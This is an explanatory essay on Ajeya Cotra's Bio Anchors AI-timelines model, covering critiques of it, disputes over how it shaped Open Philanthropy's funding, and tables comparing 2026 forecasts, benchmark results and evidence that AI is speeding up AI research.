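This is weaker evidence because the model can be repaired in more than one way. Hobbhahn, Crox and others did it largely by lowering the training requirement. Alexander also judges the repaired model partly by whether its date "matches the current vibes", so if those vibes are wrong, a model that matches them is wrong too.

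Still, the repair has some value, because researchers measured algorithmic progress for its own sake and didn't choose a rate to produce a particular date. The model also let Alexander find the mistake. If Cotra had announced only that AI would arrive in 2050, nobody could have checked which of her beliefs was wrong.

His other lesson is about what he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Some critics noticed that Cotra's model could be wrong and concluded there was nothing to worry about. Alexander replies that AI could just as well arrive earlier than predicted as later.

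Yudkowsky makes a related point through an imaginary character called Humbali, who says that anyone unsure about AI should spread their probability more widely and therefore expect it later. Yudkowsky asks him about a median of 50,000 years from now. That spreads the probability very widely indeed. But if the chance is the same every year, it leaves only

1 − 2^(−1,000/50,000) ≈ 1.4%

for the next thousand years, which is an extremely confident prediction. Humbali's mistake is to think that a later date is automatically a more modest one.

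The argument also applies to people who expect AI soon. Uncertainty about Cotra's inputs is a reason to give more probability to both early and late dates, but it isn't enough on its own to favor one over the other. Alexander advises treating such forecasts as small updates that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty.

Others doubt that a published number is worth even that. A commenter on the LessWrong response was once asked to estimate the market for carbon fibre in cars ten years ahead. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a thousand, so instead of publishing a number, the commenter drew a flowchart of possible developments and how to respond to them. The commenter who raised social pressure would also prefer forecasters to describe what AGI will be like, arguing that before the Industrial Revolution, knowing which industries would change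 first would have been more useful than knowing the date.

### Who learned anything from it?

Cotra's model gives 2050 with her inputs and about 2030 with Kokotajlo's. In the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a commenter, apparently Yudkowsky himself, asked why people didn't just admit that they started with an intuition and then looked for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo answered that he thought the model had changed his intuitions, though it was hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said he used this one to express and refine his intuitions and sometimes to change them.

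A model can be informative even if people get different dates from it. They can use it to see what someone has to believe to expect AI by 2030, and two people who disagree can find out whether they differ about spending, algorithms or the size of the brain. But a reader who sees only the median learns none of this. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that the many alternative calculations would mainly lead readers to treat the whole report as more authoritative.

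The best evidence that the report influenced Open Philanthropy comes from Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders. He wrote in 2021 that the method was the biggest input into his thinking about timelines, apart from his trust in other people's views. A comment under the same post, apparently also his, adds that Cotra's work lengthened his timelines because some biological arguments for an early date turned out weaker than he had thought. If AI does arrive early, the report moved his estimate in the wrong direction.

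The report's effect on grants is less clear. Yudkowsky believes the foundation based its grants on late dates for AI and low estimates of the danger. He recalls its staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented its views, and that the chances of funding for his institute, MIRI, would depend on views like those. He asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT's release, people who expected AI sooner had real power over grants. He said it wouldn't be enough to show that the foundation had tolerated them.

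Several replies on LessWrong to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* disputed Yudkowsky's account. One commenter had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety was aimed at cases in which AI came within thirty years and the risk was above 10%. The commenter said many staff thought these cases were likely enough, and that money could do the most good in them. Someone who helped build Davidson's model, which had an earlier median, said its basic argument was in place by December 2021 and the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT was released. This is evidence against the idea that the foundation changed its mind only when everyone else did.

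Yudkowsky was not persuaded and argued that funders who think a danger is probably distant end up paying for papers that do more harm than good. He also said that when Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views, it gave all the prize money to arguments for later dates and lower risk. Both sides rely mostly on memory and on impressions of what the staff believed, so it is hard to connect Cotra's median to any particular grant.

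Cotra's 15% estimate for 2036 may have mattered more than her median of 2050, because Open Philanthropy had mainly wanted to know the chance of an early arrival. A 15% chance was enough to justify spending a lot of money on AI safety, even if 2050 was the best single guess. Yudkowsky rejects this defence by comparing the situation to a sinking ship. In his analogy, he is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats when a man in an expensive suit stands up and announces a 10% chance that the ship will sink as early as next week. The passengers might then take the problem seriously and still not leave in time.

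## Forecasts since the essay, and whether the 2050s are ruled out

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and that people now argue about dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. His own probabilities are less definite. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives AGI, which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If the chance that AGI has not arrived kept halving every 11 years, as it does between 2034 and 2045, it would be about 18% in 2050 and 10% in 2060. The 2050s would then get about 8%, which is unlikely but not implausible.

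The 2050s look more likely for AI's effect on the economy. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them. Adding those ten years to his median date for that ability gives 2044, and the median for the two steps together is probably a little later, because either could take a very long time. His most likely scenario is faster, with AGI in 2031, more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s and explosive growth around 2040. Still, someone with his medians can't rule out the 2050s for the transformed economy in Cotra's definition of TAI.

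### The forecasts of 2026

Most forecasts with early dates concern AI research and software, and each group has its own milestones:

- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI: AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
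- Parity: removing the AIs from a field would slow it more than removing all the people. Cotra applies this to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants.
- Self-sufficient AI: AI systems and their machinery could survive and multiply if all humans died.

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates earlier in April, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made little change in August, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger one in November. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, gave his dates beside Cotra's in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts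 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which uses deliberately conservative assumptions, came out two days before Alexander's essay.

The later dates come from two sources. The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates the journalist Timothy B. Lee.

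| Forecaster | Issued | Milestone | Median | Other probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | February 2026 | Over 99% of AI research and development automated | late 2032 | – |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | – |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 | – |
| Cotra | spring 2026 | AI research parity | early 2030 | – |
| Cotra | spring 2026 | AI production parity | mid-2032 | – |
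| Greenblatt | spring 2026 | AI research parity | early 2031 | 30% by end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | spring 2026 | Production parity, including warfare | late 2034 | – |
| Panel of experts | June 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | assumes it comes this century |
| Panel of superforecasters | June 2026 | Same | 2047 | assumes it comes this century |
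| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | – |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | – | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Alexander | undated | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| Cotra | undated | Self-sufficient AI | within 10 years | – |
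| Lee | undated | Self-sufficient AI | 50 years away | under 10% within 20 years, 10% to 20% never |

The panel's forecasts contradict Alexander's claim that the 2050s have disappeared from the discussion. Two months after he published the essay, about half of its experts had medians of 2050 or later, even assuming that the milestone would arrive this century. His claim is true of a narrower group, the people he reads most.

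The AI Futures group is also forecasting something slightly different from the others. Since August it has forecast what happens if companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so if a government slowed AI down, the real dates would be later, but that wouldn't prove the forecasts wrong.

### How much the definitions explain

Cotra argues on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that changing the definition of powerful AI "can easily double or triple" the median wait for someone who expects it within a few years. Doubling or tripling a four-year wait would move a forecast from 2030 to 2034 or 2038, which is still before 2050.

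Alexander also forecasts a stricter milestone than AGI, which allows a rough estimate of how much of his difference with the panel comes from definitions. His median forecast is that AI will clearly outdo the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten about four years after AGI, or around 2038. The panel's medians are 9 to 12 years later than that. So a stricter definition seems to explain about four of the 13 to 16 years between Alexander and the panel. It may explain more, because the panel's milestone covers *every* non-physical occupation, and one profession that is hard to automate could delay it for years.

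People also disagree about when the same milestone will arrive. In April, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the Automated Coder were two years apart. The AI Futures Project attributes the difference to Kokotajlo thinking that such an AI doesn't need to be as reliable, and that the tasks it has to automate are shorter after accounting for several people working on them in parallel. The largest disagreement in the table, about 40 years, is between Cotra and Lee, who were discussing the same milestone in the same conversation. Lee has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, and expects anything physical to be slow and to need a lot of capital.

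### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Cotra published numerical predictions on Planned Obsolescence on 14 January, after first scoring her predictions for 2025. She had overestimated AI's progress on nearly every benchmark but badly underestimated revenue, expecting $17 billion a year when it reached about $30.5 billion. Her record is therefore mixed, and she has not always expected developments too late.

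| Quantity at the end of 2026 | Cotra's median in January | 20th to 80th percentile | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon METR reports | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours in March |
| Top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | – | 174 in November |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | $100 billion by July for OpenAI and Anthropic alone |

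Cotra abandoned the first of these within two months. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that take people more than eight hours, and she no longer thought it plausible that AI would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months.

She also questioned whether very long tasks are a separate kind of difficulty. A year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter pieces, unlike an hour of debugging, which nobody can usefully divide among several people. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, AI managers might divide a project of any size among AI workers. Cotra doubted this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The argument still supports Alexander's view that AGI doesn't need a horizon of years.

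In January Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that a leading company could fire its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. Other forecasters told her this was a bit high. In March she thought 10% was about right again, and that automation was much more likely in the next three to five years. For the first time, she said, she saw no "solid trend" showing that it wasn't coming soon. Christiano, who had advised her on the 2020 report, wrote much the same that month. Wiblin quotes him in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* as saying that one to four years was consistent with existing trends.

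Cotra's median for AI production parity, which was mid-2032, is the closest of her medians to her original subject, because an economy in which AI does most of the work of building and powering more AI could plausibly grow ten times faster. By this comparison, her forecast has moved about 18 years earlier since 2020, almost exactly the error Alexander attributes to her.

### What happened to other people's forecasts

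The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks into one score. According to Wiblin, it rose steadily from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster once reasoning models appeared in September 2024. When Cotra made her prediction in January, the highest score was 154 and the index was rising by 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. That is a gain of 20 points in ten months, which would have taken about 1.3 years at the January rate.

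Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised in six months generally took six to 18 months.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
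|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 (AI researchers) | apparently September 2026 |

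The last row is the most relevant to the 2050s. In December 2024, more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey, and their median forecast was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in the 2050s. Todd, who expected progress sooner than most, had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, but reports that AI seems to have solved one of the problems less than two years after the survey.

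Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a computer can often check the answer. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. The scores are a good reason to discount the panel's late dates for what AI can do, but a much weaker reason to discount late dates for a transformed economy, where the cautious forecasters haven't yet been wrong.

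### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Alexander wrote in February that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed evidence since then. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

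METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The factor was 1.9 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

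METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Splitting a doubling in logarithms gives

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7,

which matches the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. The same calculation with METR's wider range gives anything from 1.2 to 2.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%.

Wiblin had reached a more cautious conclusion in July. Anthropic's Mythos model represented roughly six months of progress in three months, but progress returned to its old rate over the next two, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos heavily in their research. He thought the most likely explanation for the jump was an unusually large training run. METR's later data weaken the case for a one-time jump, but a larger model could still explain part of the gain.

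Kokotajlo's group had not expected a speed-up of this size. Their August forecast relied partly on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a factor of 2, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes

log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings,

or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Less than three months later METR published its report. Even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up of 1.7 by November a probability below 4%.

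They responded partly by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The filtered date deserves the least trust, because METR's estimate had a probability below 4% in their model. That suggests the model may well be wrong, and discarding the simulations that disagree doesn't fix it. They looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

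Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if faster research produces still faster research, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. One year's data isn't enough to tell whether the acceleration compounds in this way. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much.

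Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI is speeding up its progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company credited its best recent result to more computation and investment. In November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

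Both statements could be true if research is getting harder. A researcher told Wiblin that work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon, yet the field had advanced at a roughly constant rate. AI could similarly do a large share of the work at DeepMind while only keeping progress steady. But the company may also have described itself differently to different audiences. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

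### The case for later dates

AI still does much worse at messy work than at work a computer can check. One of Wiblin's examples is an AI that manages a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Greenblatt found that judgement was improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to carry out long tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that models have matched professionals on GDPval, a test of realistic job tasks, without much visible effect on the economy.

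These examples are from the first half of 2026, and AI has improved quickly since. They matter because nobody knows whether skill at checkable work carries over to other work. If it doesn't, AI could become superhuman at programming but remain a poor manager for a long time.

The supply of chips is a more predictable obstacle. Wiblin says the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. He also says that by 2030 AI will be using so much of the world's chip and memory production that it can't keep growing by taking supply from phones and games. Greenblatt expects growth in training computation to start slowing within about three years, and Alexander expects a bottleneck around 2028.

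Cotra's formula can show whether such a slowdown would move the forecast back to the 2050s. In the table, physical compute starts at GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and grows fivefold a year until 2028, then 1.4-fold a year, about as fast as chips get cheaper. Algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020, with no cap. In the last column, algorithmic progress also slows in 2028, to Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year.

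| Training requirement, in FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Only physical compute slows | Algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|
| 10^35 (near the middle of Cotra's distribution) | 2033 | 2039 |
| 10^38 (long horizon) | 2037 | 2050 |
| 10^41 (evolution) | 2042 | 2062 |

A chip shortage alone would not delay transformative AI until the 2050s, since even the evolution anchor's requirement becomes affordable in 2042. Algorithmic progress would also have to slow, which could happen if researchers need ever more computation to find and use better methods. Gundlach and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility, and Alexander lists it among his reasons for expecting later dates.

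Even with both slowdowns, the compute requirement would have to be about a thousand times larger than the middle of Cotra's distribution to delay the forecast until 2050 or later. Her weights give requirements that large a little over a quarter of the probability, so a forecaster who accepted her weights and expected both slowdowns would give 2050 or later roughly the same probability. METR's findings at Anthropic make the slowdown in algorithmic progress harder to believe, because it would have to start just as AI begins to do more of the research.
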